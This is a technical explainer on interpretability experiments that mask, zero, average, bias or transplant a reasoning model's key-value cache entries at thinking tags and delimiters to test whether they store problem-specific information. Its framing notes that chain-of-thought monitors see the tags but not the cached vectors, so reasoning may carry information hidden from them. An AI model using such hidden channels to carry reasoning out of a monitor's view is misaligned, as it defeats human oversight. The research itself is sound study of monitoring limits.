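# Ablating and patching the key-value cache at thinking tags and delimiters

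## Thinking tags, delimiters and what the key-value cache keeps of them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives its answer. The work usually sits between two fixed tokens, an opening tag and a closing tag, and the answer follows the closing tag. Blank lines divide the reasoning into steps, and some experiments add special summary tokens or rows of meaningless dots. For every token it processes, the model stores a set of vectors in its key-value cache. The markers look the same whatever the question, but the vectors stored at a closing tag after a geometry problem can differ from those stored at the same tag after a problem about train timetables. The model can use those vectors when it processes later tokens. To test whether it does, researchers remove, weaken or replace the vectors stored at the marker and measure how the answer changes. The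 result matters for AI safety because a chain-of-thought monitor, a person or program that judges a model by reading its written reasoning, can see the tag but not the vectors.

### The markers

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, describe the common format, in which an opening tag begins a reasoning phase and a closing tag ends it before the answering phase. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared the log-probabilities that models assign to their own tokens and found that a confidence measure was 3 to 20 percent higher in the answer than in the reasoning. The closing tag therefore coincides with a change in behaviour, but this comparison can't show that the tag causes it.

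The model can generate a tag itself, or the software around the model can write it into the sequence beforehand, which engineers call prefilling. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) gives the example of DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek's models, which prefills the opening tag to switch thinking on and the closing tag to switch it off. Some models have no thinking tags. OpenAI's GPT-OSS writes a channel token followed by "analysis" before its reasoning and another channel token followed by "final" before its answer, and a parser sends the two streams to different places. GPT-OSS chooses its channel without a prefill. For the tests described here, a channel token is the same kind of object as a tag.

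Paragraph breaks are a looser kind of marker. They happen to fall where one thought ends, out of layout habit, but nobody designed them as boundaries between phases. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) split the reasoning of two small DeepSeek models into steps at every double line break, and many other studies split reasoning the same way. Full stops and other separators are similarly loose markers for smaller units of text.

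Other markers exist because someone trained the model to use them. In *HybridThinker* (2026), after each step of reasoning the model processes a fixed sequence of learned "memory tokens", whose cached vectors serve as a compressed summary of the step. The step's own vectors stay available for only a few more steps. Pause tokens are simpler learned tokens that give the model extra positions to compute at before it answers. Filler is ordinary but meaningless text, such as repeated dots. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, explains that filler could help because its positions provide room for parallel computation. A reasoning trace provides this room too, but its words also record steps that build on one another.

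### How a later token reads an earlier one

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, picture this as a column above each token. The vector is called the residual stream. Each component of a layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Attention is the only component that brings in information from other columns. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

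Each layer contains several attention heads. From the residual stream at every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. When the model processes the token at position $i$, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_j = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_m}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j \le i} p_j v_j$$

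Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores $s_j$ into the weights $p_j$. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Another matrix then maps the output into the residual stream at position $i$. "Reading" an earlier token refers only to this computation.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. During training the model processes a whole text at once, and the mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Later tokens therefore can't change the keys and values of a token the model has already processed, so the model can compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. The cache has a separate entry for every layer. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small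 model with 28 layers. Its cache therefore holds 28 layers' worth of keys and values for a single closing tag.

Deng and colleagues point out that attention is also the only operation that uses the cache. This makes the cache a good place to intervene, since anything a later token gets directly from the marker must come through the formula above. But the marker can also affect later tokens indirectly, through the first token of the answer. The vector at the top of the closing tag's column determines that token's probabilities, and this prediction doesn't depend on later tokens reading the tag's cached entries. If an experimenter edits those entries after the model has processed the tag, the first answer token stays the same, and it can still pass information to later tokens because it is part of the text they read.

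### What can be in a marker's entry

Deng and colleagues set out how the model computes a token's cache entries. At each layer, it normalises the residual stream at the token, multiplies the result by one fixed matrix to get the key and by another to get the value, and then rotates the key by an angle that encodes the token's position. At the first layer, the stream contains only the embedding, the vector that represents the token in the vocabulary. Every closing tag therefore has the same first-layer value, and its first-layer key varies only with position. From the second layer upward, the stream also includes what attention has gathered from earlier tokens, so only the entries at these layers can hold information about the problem.

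The causal mask limits what the cache entries at a thinking tag can reflect. An opening tag normally comes after the question and before any reasoning, so its entries can reflect the question, and conceivably a guess at the answer, but no intermediate result that the model writes later. A closing tag comes after both the question and the reasoning, so its entries could reflect all of it.

Markers are attractive to test because a closing tag is always the same token, so any problem-specific information that later tokens get by attending to it must come from its cached keys and values. An ordinary reasoning token, such as the number 17, carries information by being 17 and not 18, and its cached entries may carry more, which takes some work to separate. The tag's position can still vary with the problem. A closing tag may come after 400 tokens of reasoning or after 4,000, and that difference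 may well correlate with the problem's difficulty. Experimenters control for this by comparing runs of equal length.

Attention weights can't replace the experiment, because heavy weight from the answer tokens on the closing tag does not necessarily mean that they get anything from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a head's attention weights determine which tokens it draws on, while what it takes from them depends separately on the values and the matrix that writes them into the residual stream.

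A tag can receive a large attention weight without carrying information about the problem. Suppose a head gives the closing tag a weight of 0.6 in two runs on different problems, and the tag's value vector $v$ is the same in both. The tag then adds $0.6\,v$ to the output in both runs, which doesn't distinguish the problems. Now suppose the weight is only 0.05 but the values are $v$ and $v'$. The tag's contribution differs between the runs by $0.05\,(v - v')$, which is small but specific to the problem. Even with a constant value vector, a key that varies with the problem changes the tag's weight and, since the weights sum to one, how much the head takes from every other token. Deng and colleagues stress that the softmax is competitive in this way, so a slight shift in a key can reorder the scores. An experiment that changes only the values would miss this effect.

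### Four things a marker might be doing

The first possibility is storage, meaning that the marker's cache entries hold information about the particular problem and later tokens use it. *HybridThinker*'s memory tokens are designed for storage, since the model soon loses access to the step they summarise. In an ordinary thinking tag, storage would be an unintended result of training.

A marker may instead signal which phase the text is in, roughly "the reasoning is over". Its entries then convey the same content for every problem. Koh and colleagues treat the closing tag this way. They also found that the printed tag alone doesn't always end the reasoning, since some models continue when software inserts it partway through.

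The marker may instead be an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no position holds information useful to it, and placing weight on a position whose value vector contributes little barely changes the head's output. Finally, the marker may do nothing that affects the answer. Removing the marker's cache entries, or replacing them with the same marker's entries from a run on another problem, should have different effects depending on which possibility is true.

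| Role | Entries removed | Entries swapped in from another problem |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The answer loses whatever the marker held, unless another copy exists | The answer shifts towards the other problem's |
| Signal | Phase behaviour goes wrong, for example reasoning continues after the closing tag | Little change, because the signal is the same in both runs |
| Sink | The surplus weight lands on other tokens and may do general damage | Little change, if the new entry draws similar weight |
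| Nothing | No change | No change |

Removing entries is a poor way to detect storage, because three of the four rows allow the answer to get worse and a fall in accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. Swapping entries works better because only storage predicts that the answer should follow the donor, the run from which the entries came. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) applied the same reasoning to COCONUT, a method in which the model reasons with internal vectors instead of written words. If those vectors encode meaningful steps, exchanging them between inputs should change the predictions significantly. The test for storage at a tag can be stricter, since damaging the model also changes its answer. It can require the answer to move from the recipient's correct result to the donor's, which is much harder to explain by damage.

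The swap can't separate the other three rows from one another, so removal is still needed. Two complications affect both tests. First, a tag can play several roles at once, because it has entries for many heads at many layers, and some heads might use it as a sink while others retrieve information from it. Second, the same information may be available elsewhere. A model that has stored "the answer is 42" at the closing tag has very likely also written 42 a few tokens earlier, where the answer tokens can attend to it directly. Removing the tag's entries may then change nothing, even though the model would have used them if 42 weren't in the text. A null result is evidence against storage only to the extent that the experiment has blocked other ways of getting the information.

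### Present, recoverable, used

Discussions of markers often confuse whether information is present, whether it is recoverable, and whether the model uses it. Information about the problem is present at a marker if the cached entries there vary with the problem in a way that could in principle reveal something about it. It is recoverable if a decoder can extract it, usually a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The model uses it if later computation depends on it, so that changing it changes the output. Information must be present to be recovered or used, but a probe can recover information that the model never uses, and can miss information that it does use if the probe can't handle the format. *Interpretability*, a university lecture by Minneker (2026), similarly distinguishes between the representational evidence that probes provide and the causal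 evidence from patching, which replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another run.

Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a tag's column may contain leftovers with no further purpose. A marker's column also has to predict the next token, which can require information about the problem. At a paragraph break, the choice of next token can affect the direction of the reasoning. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* had two language models label the steps in reasoning traces and found that "Wait" at the start of a step introduced reflection more than 90 percent of the time. To choose between "Wait" and "So", the column above the line break needs some information about how the work is going. A probe might well find that information even if no later token read the break's cached entries. A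 successful probe at a marker is therefore compatible with all four roles.

Causal evidence requires the right intervention. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) looked for points in reasoning traces where the model's internal vectors share the most information with the correct answer. Many fell on words that prompt further reflection, which the paper calls "thinking tokens", though they are ordinary words, not tags. Setting the probability of generating these words to zero markedly reduced performance, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) took nearly the opposite view of words like "wait" and "but", which appeared an average of 106 times per response across 6,023 responses. It concluded that models can reason effectively, and often more efficiently, without them.

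Neither result shows whether the model uses the information held at those positions. Banning "wait" changes what the model writes next and may remove a whole paragraph of checking, which could account for the entire drop in performance. To test whether the model uses the information at a marker, an experiment has to keep the text up to and including the marker unchanged and alter only the cached keys and values.

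## How to remove a marker from the cache: masking, zeroing, averaging and biasing

Researchers remove a marker's cached keys and values in several ways, which affect the model differently. Some edits stop later tokens from attending to the marker. Others leave an empty vector in its place, which later tokens still attend to. These differences follow from the attention formula and are visible even in an attention head that reads only three tokens.

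Suppose an answer token's query has a score of 3 with the closing tag, 1 with a reasoning token and 0 with a question token. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the three value vectors are $v_m$, $v_r$ and $v_q$, the head's output is $0.844\,v_m + 0.114\,v_r + 0.042\,v_q$.

### Masking

Masking sets the marker's score to minus infinity before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for tokens that come later in the text. The marker's weight becomes zero, and the softmax renormalises the others:

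$$s_m \to -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad p'_m = 0, \qquad p'_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_m} \ \text{ for } j \neq m$$

In the example, the reasoning token's weight rises to 0.731, which is 6.4 times its previous value, and the question token's weight rises to 0.269. Masking a heavily attended marker therefore removes the marker's contribution and also amplifies everything else. If the marker's weight were 0.05, the other weights would grow by only about 5 percent, and the amplification would hardly matter.

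Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this edit in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, calling it attention knockout and modelling it on genetics experiments. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and blocked the last token from attending to the subject's tokens in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the model's original, correct prediction by up to 60 percent. They stress that the method tests where information travels, not where it is stored.

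### Zeroing the value, the key or both

Zeroing the value leaves the scores and weights alone and deletes the marker's term from the sum:

$$v_m \to 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{output}' = \text{output} - p_m v_m$$

Zeroing the marker's value vector changes the example's output to $0.114\,v_r + 0.042\,v_q$. The head still puts 84 percent of its attention on the marker, but the marker adds nothing to the output. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses this edit to measure how much one token depends on another. It does not delete the token's input vector because that would also change keys and queries, and therefore the whole attention pattern. For a marker, however, zeroing the value leaves any effect of a problem-specific key in place.

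Zeroing the key sounds like the natural way to stop a token from being found, but it doesn't do that. The dot product of any query with a zero vector is 0, and a score of 0 is an ordinary score whose exponential is 1. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens. Then

$$k_m \to 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p'_m = \frac{1}{Z+1}, \qquad p'_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z+1} \ \text{ for } j \neq m$$

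In the example $Z = 3.72$, so the weights become 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The head still attends to the marker, with the same weight as the question token, and the marker's value vector is unchanged. Zeroing the key can even increase the marker's weight. If the marker's original score had been −2, zeroing the key would have raised its weight about sixfold, from 0.035 to 0.212.

Zeroing both the key and the value gives the same weights as zeroing the key alone but drops the marker's value, so the output is $0.576\,v_r + 0.212\,v_q$. Gong (2026) explains in *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* why this differs from a mask. A token with a zero key and a zero value adds nothing to the sum of values, but it adds 1 to the softmax denominator $Z$, which multiplies every existing weight by $Z/(Z+1)$. The output is therefore the masked output multiplied by that factor, which is 0.79 here.

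The factor can be much smaller in the heads where a marker is most likely to be an attention sink. Suppose the other two tokens score −3 and −4 because neither is useful to the query. Then $Z$ is about 0.07, and a zeroed marker takes 94 percent of the weight while contributing nothing, which is roughly what a sink does. Masking the same marker puts all the weight on two tokens that previously received little. An experimenter who zeroes the marker's key and value might then conclude that the marker does nothing, while one who masks it sees the answer get much worse.

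### Mean replacement

Mean replacement puts the marker's average entry, taken over many examples, in place of the particular one. It removes what is specific to the current problem and keeps what the marker has in common across problems, so a marker that only signals the phase or absorbs surplus attention should go on doing so. Averaging the values is straightforward. The keys need more care because they include position. As *KVBoost* (2026) points out, the cache stores each key with its positional rotation already applied, so a key from position 50 needs a further rotation of 1,000 steps before the model can use it at position 1,050. Averaging raw keys from closing tags at different positions would mix vectors turned through different angles. The average should therefore undo each rotation first and apply the current position's rotation afterwards:

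$$\bar v_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_m^{(n)}, \qquad \bar k_m = R_{p}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{p_n}^{-1}\, k_m^{(n)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $p_n$ is the marker's position in example $n$, $p$ is its position in the current run and $R$ is the rotation. If the mean key scored 2.5 against the example's query, the weights would be 0.766, 0.171 and 0.063, which are fairly close to the original weights. The choice of examples also matters, because an average over arithmetic problems still contains whatever distinguishes arithmetic from chemistry, and only an average over both would remove it.

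### Attention biasing

Biasing adds a constant to the marker's score. Koh and colleagues used it on closing tags that software had inserted before the model finished reasoning. They did so at every layer and head, for every token after the tag. The softmax then gives new weights:

$$s_m \to s_m + \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p'_m = \frac{e^{\alpha} p_m}{1 - p_m + e^{\alpha} p_m}, \qquad p'_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_m + e^{\alpha} p_m} \ \text{ for } j \neq m$$

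Adding a bias $\alpha$ to the marker's attention score multiplies the odds of attending to it, $p_m/(1-p_m)$, by $e^{\alpha}$. In the example, $\alpha = 1$ raises the marker's weight from 0.844 to 0.936 and $\alpha = -1$ lowers it to 0.665. Masking is the limit as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity. Zeroing the key is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to minus the marker's original score, so the size of the change in weight, and whether the weight rises or falls, vary from query to query.

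A bias has the advantage that an experimenter can vary $\alpha$ gradually and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Koh and colleagues did this and found that more attention to the inserted tag made models less likely to continue reasoning. But a positive bias scales up everything in the marker's entry together, whether that is a fact about the problem or a general signal to stop, and it also reduces the weight on every other token.

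| Edit | Marker | Reasoning token | Question token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | $0.844v_m + 0.114v_r + 0.042v_q$ |
| Masking | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | $0.731v_r + 0.269v_q$ |
| Zeroed value | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | $0.114v_r + 0.042v_q$ |
| Zeroed key | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | $0.212v_m + 0.576v_r + 0.212v_q$ |
| Both zeroed | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | $0.576v_r + 0.212v_q$ |
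| Mean entry (if its key scores 2.5) | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 | $0.766\bar v_m + 0.171v_r + 0.063v_q$ |
| Bias, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | $0.936v_m + 0.047v_r + 0.017v_q$ |

### Which readers, layers and heads

A mask applies to a pair of tokens, a reader and a source, so the experimenter can choose which tokens lose access to the source. Geva and colleagues blocked only the last token of the prompt from attending to the source tokens. *Back to the Question* (2026), which examines how irrelevant images mislead models that take both pictures and text, compares blocking every group of tokens from attending to the distractor images with blocking only the text tokens. Zeroing or averaging a cache entry changes it for every later token, so the experimenter can control which readers are affected only by choosing when to make the edit. In many current models, several query heads also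 share one cached key and value, so a cache edit affects all of those heads, whereas a mask can target just one.

Experimenters usually edit all heads but not always all layers. Geva and colleagues used windows of 9 layers out of 48 in GPT-2 and 5 out of 28 in GPT-J. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) blocks a path over 3 layers at a time and reports that its results hold for other window sizes. Narrow windows show roughly which layers read the marker, but a null result from one is weak evidence. A later token can still read the marker in layers outside the window, or read a neighbour that has already done so. For this reason, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocked attention to suspected working-memory positions in the final two layers together. The mask has to cover every layer to rule out that the answer reads the marker at all.

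Some models need different procedures in different layers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studies Qwen3.5, which mixes softmax attention with linear attention. Linear attention has no softmax to renormalise the weights, and it combines past tokens into a running state, so the cache has no separate row for the marker in those layers. The paper therefore intervenes on the value vectors there and leaves queries, keys and gates unchanged. If an experiment masked only the softmax layers of such a model, the marker could still affect later tokens through the linear-attention layers.

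### Deleting the row

An experimenter can also delete the marker's row from the cache. If nothing else changes, this is the same as masking the marker for every later token at the layers concerned. The complication is position. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) distinguishes dropping entries, which leaves the retained ones as they were, from repositioning, which rotates the remaining keys to close the gap. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) gives the rotation for moving an entry from position $p$ to $p'$:

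$$k' = R_{p'}\,R_{p}^{-1}\,k, \qquad v' = v$$

Repositioning leaves the values the same but changes the distances between the moved keys and the new queries, which can change the attention weights. It therefore adds a second intervention to the removal.

Leaving the gap is cleaner for a single marker if the software keeps the original numbering. If you delete the paragraph break at position 40 from a cache with positions 0 to 99, the next token should still go at position 100. Software that finds the position by counting rows will put it at 99, where the last reasoning token already is. Bad numbering can have a large effect when many rows are deleted. In *SelKV* (2026), a method for compressing the cache, switching off repositioning sent about 15 percent of outputs from short-context models into repetition loops. On long-context models with more than three quarters of the entries deleted,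 repositioning itself could harm retrieval. One missing row should do far less damage, but a control that deletes an unimportant row in the same way would show whether it does any.

### Direct and indirect paths

Tokens between the marker and the answer may have attended to the marker before the edit. An answer token can get the marker's information from them without attending to the marker itself. What an edit measures therefore depends on whether those tokens keep their old cache entries.

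Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, state this exactly for a related case, the path from the question to the answer. Their method lets the model write its reasoning normally and then masks the question from every answer token, at every layer and head. Let $z$ be the question, $y$ the answer, and $h_X$ the cached states at the reasoning tokens. Their proposition is that under the mask

$$p(y \mid z, h_X) = p(y \mid h_X)$$

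Once the reasoning states $h_X$ are fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer, because the masked attention weights are exactly zero and only attention moves information between positions. The question can therefore affect the answer only through $h_X$ and the answer tokens already written. But the model computed $h_X$ while attending to the question, and the mask does not remove the information about the question that those states already contain, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

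In *CASE*, such a mask had little effect on accuracy. It covered the question but left the answer options visible. On 500 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.2 percent without the mask and 93.4 percent with it, before any of the extra training that *CASE* also involves. On the harder ARC-Challenge, the score fell from 86.2 to 84.4 percent. These small changes don't show that the answer is independent of the question, because the model had already used the question to write its reasoning, and the reasoning text and its cached states remained available. Similarly, a null result from masking a marker doesn't show that the answer is independent of the marker.

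The alternative is to recompute the tokens after the marker, so that they don't attend to it either. *PatchKV* (2026) explains that changing an earlier span can change the keys and values of every later token, and that a rotation corrects a key's position but no similarly simple operation corrects its content or the value. The old entries therefore can't simply be reused. In practice, the experimenter runs the model again over the same text with the marker masked from all later tokens. This removes the marker's influence, both direct and through intermediate states, while keeping the wording of the reasoning fixed. If the model also generates the reasoning again, the measurement includes the marker's influence on the wording too.

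Keeping the old entries takes much less compute, and Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried it as a shortcut in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main method removes one step of a reasoning trace at a time, runs the model on the rest, and records how far the log-probability of each later step falls. The shortcut instead sets the removed step's attention weights to zero within a single layer and divides the other weights by one minus the total weight removed, as in the masking formula. They call this an approximation because it ignores how removing the step would change the keys and values of later steps.

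To compare the methods, they deleted the steps that each had ranked as most important and measured how much the log-probability of later text dropped. On grade-school maths problems with DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, full recomputation scored 231 and the shortcut 107, where higher is better. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 167 and 58. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the neglected indirect effects, because the shortcut also skips the layers between the edited one and the output. The comparison is still a reason not to treat the result of a one-layer edit with old cache entries as the total effect of removing something.

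Wang and colleagues compared masking with recomputation more directly. In a variant of *CASE*, they deleted the question and had the model reprocess its written reasoning. They measured how often the answer changed when they substituted a different question but kept the reasoning text. On ARC-Easy the rate was 0.002 with masking and 0.202 with deletion, and on ARC-Challenge it was 0.008 and 0.180. One might expect the opposite, since deletion should leave less of the question to respond to. But deletion also changes the prompt and all the reasoning states, and the model sampled its answers with some randomness, so less stable answers may account for part of the gap. I wouldn't take these rates as a measure of leakage, but they show that the two procedures are not interchangeable.

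Thousands of reasoning tokens may attend to an opening tag before the answer begins, so masking the tag from the answer tokens alone tests only a small part of its possible influence. Only answer tokens follow a closing tag, so masking it from all of them stops any later token from attending to its cached entries. The closing tag can then affect the answer only through the first answer token.

### The replacement can decide the result

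Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, compared several replacements under otherwise identical conditions. They overwrote the cached entries of the whole prompt, not of a single marker, in four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In each edit, they let the model generate $W$ tokens (the onset), replaced the entries at layer $L$ (the layer cutoff) and every layer above it, and then let the model continue from the altered cache.

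There were five kinds of donor content. One was all zeros for both keys and values. Another came from a blank prompt, which kept the chat template (the fixed text that marks off the user's message) but replaced the message with the letter "a" repeated to the same length. The other three came from prompts for programming tasks: a different problem needing the same algorithm, one needing a different algorithm from the same family, and one needing an algorithm from another family.

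Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, solved 90 of 100 sampled grade-school maths problems with its cache intact. The table gives its results for zeros and for the blank prompt.

| Layers replaced | Onset | Zeros | Blank prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6 ($L = 30$) | Immediately | 48% | 88% |
| Top 9 ($L = 27$) | Immediately | 1% | not quoted in the text |
| Top 9 ($L = 27$) | Tokens needed to reach 87% | about 170 | 25 |

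With the top 6 layers replaced, an experimenter who used zeros would report that the model depends heavily on those entries, while one who used the blank prompt would report that it hardly needs the information they hold about the problem. With 9 layers zeroed, the model answered a question about the price of dog grooming by repeating "dog" without end. With the blank prompt instead, it wrote a coherent calculation but took 10 percent off the price rather than the 30 percent given in the question. The wrong discount looks like the result of lost information, but the repetition looks like a broken model. Zeros may well break the model by putting the cache in a state that never occurs in normal use.

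One possible cause is that the zeroed tokens take attention weight away from the others. Each zeroed token adds 1 to the denominator of the attention formula, so a prompt of 100 zeroed tokens adds 100. In a head where the remaining exponentials sum to 3.72, as in the worked example, the tokens that still carry information would share under 4 percent of the weight. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did not include a masking condition, which would have shown whether this dilution explains the collapse. Because zeroing a single closing tag adds only 1 to the denominator, the size of their gap won't carry over to that case.

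The content of the replacement mattered more at lower layers. On the programming tasks, the blank prompt did the least damage and donors from another family of algorithms did the most. The donor's content could also appear in the output. In one case, the researchers asked the model for a merge sort of points by distance from the origin. After it had generated 15 tokens, they replaced the entries from layer 12 upward with those from a prompt for a bubble sort of email addresses. The model kept the requested function name but wrote a bubble sort that split its inputs at the "@" sign.

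## How to transplant a marker's cached entries from another run and score the result

A transplant copies a marker's cached keys and values from one run (the donor) into a run on a different problem (the recipient). If the marker stores information about the problem, the recipient's answer should move towards the donor's.

### The procedure

Suppose the recipient's problem is "Ana has 17 apples and buys 5 more. How many does she have?", and the donor's problem is the same with 18 apples. The reasoning is "17 + 5 = 22" in one run and "18 + 5 = 23" in the other, and a closing tag follows. To test whether the answer tokens read the sum from the tag, an experimenter would take these steps:

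1. Build the matched pair. Both texts have the same number of tokens, so the closing tag has the same position $m$ in each, and they differ only in the numbers.
2. Run the model over each text, up to and including the closing tag, and keep both caches.
3. Copy the donor's key and value at position $m$ into the recipient's cache, at every layer $\ell$ and every head:

$$k^{R}_{\ell,m} \leftarrow k^{D}_{\ell,m}, \qquad v^{R}_{\ell,m} \leftarrow v^{D}_{\ell,m} \qquad \text{for all } \ell$$

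4. Give the model the same opening words for its answer, such as "The answer is", and let it continue from the edited cache.
5. Compare the result with the unedited answers of both runs. Then exchange donor and recipient, and repeat with many pairs.

With the equal lengths in step 1, the experimenter doesn't have to rotate the donor's keys, and the length of the reasoning can't act as a clue. A model rarely produces reasoning of the same length on two problems, so the experimenter has to write the reasoning or generate many traces and keep those that match. Either choice makes the test less typical of ordinary use.

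The opening words in step 4 are needed because the transplant can't change the first token after the tag. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) dealt with this by using two-digit answers. Two runs both produced 1 as the first digit but had different cached entries at the position before it. The researchers swapped those entries before the model processed the 1 and measured the effect on the second digit.

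The answer tokens can still attend to the 22 in the recipient's reasoning, so a stricter test also masks the reasoning from them, leaving the tag as their main remaining source of information.

### Why the transplant covers every layer

The cache has a separate entry for each layer, so a transplant replaces everything later tokens can attend to at the marker's position only if it covers every layer.

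In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, the two caches differed at one position, in layers 30 to 35 only. Replacing all the entries that differed reproduced the other run's continuation exactly. This has to happen if the software works, and the paper treats it as a check on the procedure. When the researchers replaced only some of these entries, the rest still influenced the continuation.

Unlike a cache transplant, patching the residual stream at one layer replaces the vector in the marker's column after layer $\ell$. The keys and values up to that layer remain the recipient's. In later layers, the model recomputes them from the donor's vector and whatever the column attends to in the recipient's text, so most of those entries match neither run. The patch also changes the next-token prediction at the marker, whereas a cache transplant made after the model has processed the marker does not.

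Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used such a patch on grade-school maths problems. They ran each problem twice, once asking for steps and once asking for the answer only. They then copied one reasoning token's vector at one layer to the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. Llama-3.1-8B solved 8.7 percent of the problems when it answered directly, but for 99.5 percent of them at least one patch led to the correct answer.

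This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every reasoning token at about half the layers. A trace of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 attempts. Patches succeeded 18 to 33 percent of the time on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same magnitude, 20.7 percent still led to the correct answer. Patches succeeded 62.5 percent of the time when the model went on to write out full reasoning, but 10.8 percent when it gave only a final answer. Some patches may therefore have worked by prompting the model to reason step by step, without supplying the solution. A transplant at a marker could do the same, so an experimenter should report the success rate over all planned transplants and check what the model wrote.

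### What to measure

Suppose that before the transplant the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the recipient's answer, 22, and 0.001 to the donor's answer, 23. The table compares two possible results of the transplant.

| | 22 | 23 | All other tokens | Change in log-probability of 23 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.099 | | |
| After, information transferred | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.320 | +4.4 | 0.24 |
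| After, model damaged | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.23 |

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, $\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the next-token distributions before and after the edit. The table groups all other tokens into a single outcome. In both cases the most likely answer is still 22, so neither the accuracy nor the number of changed answers shows an effect. The divergence is nearly the same in both because it measures any change in the distribution. Only the log-probability of the donor's answer distinguishes transfer from damage.

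The rank of the donor's answer among all tokens is another measure of partial transfer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used it for transplants at filler tokens, where most changed answers were corrupted. But a rank can improve from 5,000 to 500 while the answer remains extremely unlikely. The log-probability of the donor's answer, 23, may also rise because the edit shifted probability from the original answer, 22, to nearby numbers, so the experimenter should subtract the rise that an unrelated donor causes.

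If every changed answer is counted, the total includes answers that the transplant merely damaged. Counting only answers that match the donor's excludes most damage but misses partial transfer. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the donor's answer from any other wrong answer, and it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Answer length is useful if the marker may be a phase signal, since a model that resumes reasoning after the closing tag will usually write more. Repetition also makes an answer longer, so someone has to read the outputs to tell the two apart.

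Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found a case where two of these measures differed greatly. Their prompts described boxes ("Box F has the needle"), gave an operation ("Swap the contents of Box F and Box B") and asked what one of the boxes contained. The operation line doesn't mention any items, but the model processed it after the descriptions, so its cached entries could hold information from them. They masked the descriptions from the question and answer tokens, then transplanted the operation line's entries, at every layer, from a run in which the boxes held different items.

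The measured effect was how far transplanting the operation line's entries moved the model's scores from the recipient's answer towards the donor's, minus the movement caused by a donor irrelevant to the question. In Llama-3.2-1B the scores moved towards the donor's answer in all 32 cases, by an average of 1.5, but the model's answer changed to the donor's in only one case.

To find out what else the cache held, Wu and Shomali trained a reader, a small set of extra weights active only at the question and answer tokens. The unmodified model still wrote the cache, so training could not add information to it. With the descriptions masked, three untrained models answered at most 6 percent of questions correctly, while the trained readers answered 75 to 100 percent correctly. Readers trained on the same questions with the descriptions visible answered at most 25 percent correctly.

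The information was therefore recoverable, although the untrained models hardly used it to answer. The form in which the cache held it is less clear, because the extra weights may have computed the answer from the entries instead of looking it up. The training also generalized poorly. In a related test that swapped the values of variables in code, readers trained on values from 10 to 25 scored only 3 to 17 percent on values from 30 to 45.

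Wu and Shomali summarize the result as donor binding, which is the share of answers that follow the donor minus the share that follow the recipient. With the operation `a = b + 1` and a trained reader, donor binding was 0.50 for questions about `a`, 0.65 for `b`, and zero for a variable that the operation didn't involve. Zero can mean that the answers divide evenly between donor and recipient or that none match either, so both shares need reporting as well.

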